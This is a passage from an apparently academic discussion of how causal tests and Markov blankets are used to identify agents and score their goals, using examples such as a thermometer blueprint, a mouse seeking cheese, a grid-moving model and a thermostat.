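All four methods need someone to say what the agent is first. MacDermott and colleagues start from a "hypothesised set of decision variables". Everitt and colleagues treat whatever the model writes between certain marks as its actions, and they left out any scaffold. Arghal and colleagues tell the model in the prompt that it is controlling an agent, the letter A in the maze, but they treat the model itself as the agent.

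The causal test comes closest to discovering agents because it identifies which of the listed variables are decisions, but the result depends on what the modeller lists. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a blueprint for a thermometer, the thermometer built from it, and whether its readings are correct. With all three listed, the blueprint is the decision and correct readings are the goal. If the modeller leaves out the blueprint, the thermometer becomes the decision, and if the readings are left out instead, the goal becomes producing a certain kind of thermometer. The number of agents can also change with the level of detail. A detailed diagram of the program with an actor and a critic contains two agents, while a coarse one contains a single agent seeking reward. When a person and a robot assistant share exactly the same goal, the algorithm wrongly treats them as one agent, as Zarncke's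 search program did with controllers that interacted.

In MacDermott and colleagues' mouse example, a Markov blanket supplies the missing boundary only after we choose which variable to draw it around. The position of the cheese affects the mouse's move, and both affect whether the mouse gets the cheese. A variable's blanket consists of its parents, its children and its children's other parents, so the blanket of the move contains the cheese's position and the outcome, which are exactly the variables we need for the score. But each of the three variables has the other two as its blanket. The rule would give an equally good boundary around the cheese's position, and we start from the move only because we already suspect that the mouse is goal-directed.

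A blanket could still be useful for listing candidates. For the model that moves a piece around a grid, a complete log gives one blanket around the model alone, one around the model with its record of earlier moves, and one around the model with its training. An engineer could swap UP and DOWN for each of these and see which ones adapt. The model alone does not adapt but the other two do, so the smallest unit that adapts is the model with its record. The causal test also distinguishes the two sides of a blanket, which conditional independence cannot do. If an engineer rewired the cooler in the control box to blow hot air, the box's designers would change the controller, but the air would still follow the same physical laws. This procedure relies almost entirely on the interventions, and an engineer who knows how the software fits together could list the same candidates without using blankets.

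Blankets are a misleading guide to which goals to score. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if some variables separate a decision from an outcome, so that the two are independent once those variables are known, the decision scores at least as high for the variables in between as for the outcome. They use this to show that an agent with plans for next week must also appear to have goals for tomorrow. A blanket separates a system from everything outside it, so the system will score at least as high for the state of its blanket as for whatever it is trying to achieve in the world. An auditor who used the blanket to choose which variables to score would find that a thermostat scores at least as high for the states of its sensor and switch as for the temperature of the room.

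On the instrumental reading, this is a reason to choose the variables by hand, according to what the auditor needs to predict. The causal test is more helpful to a realist, because whether a given unit adapts is a fact about that unit. But larger units often adapt too. The model with its record adapts within minutes, the model with its training within hours or months, and the company that owns both when its customers complain. If adapting makes something an agent, all three are agents, and the realist still needs a reason to say that the goal belongs to one of them in particular.
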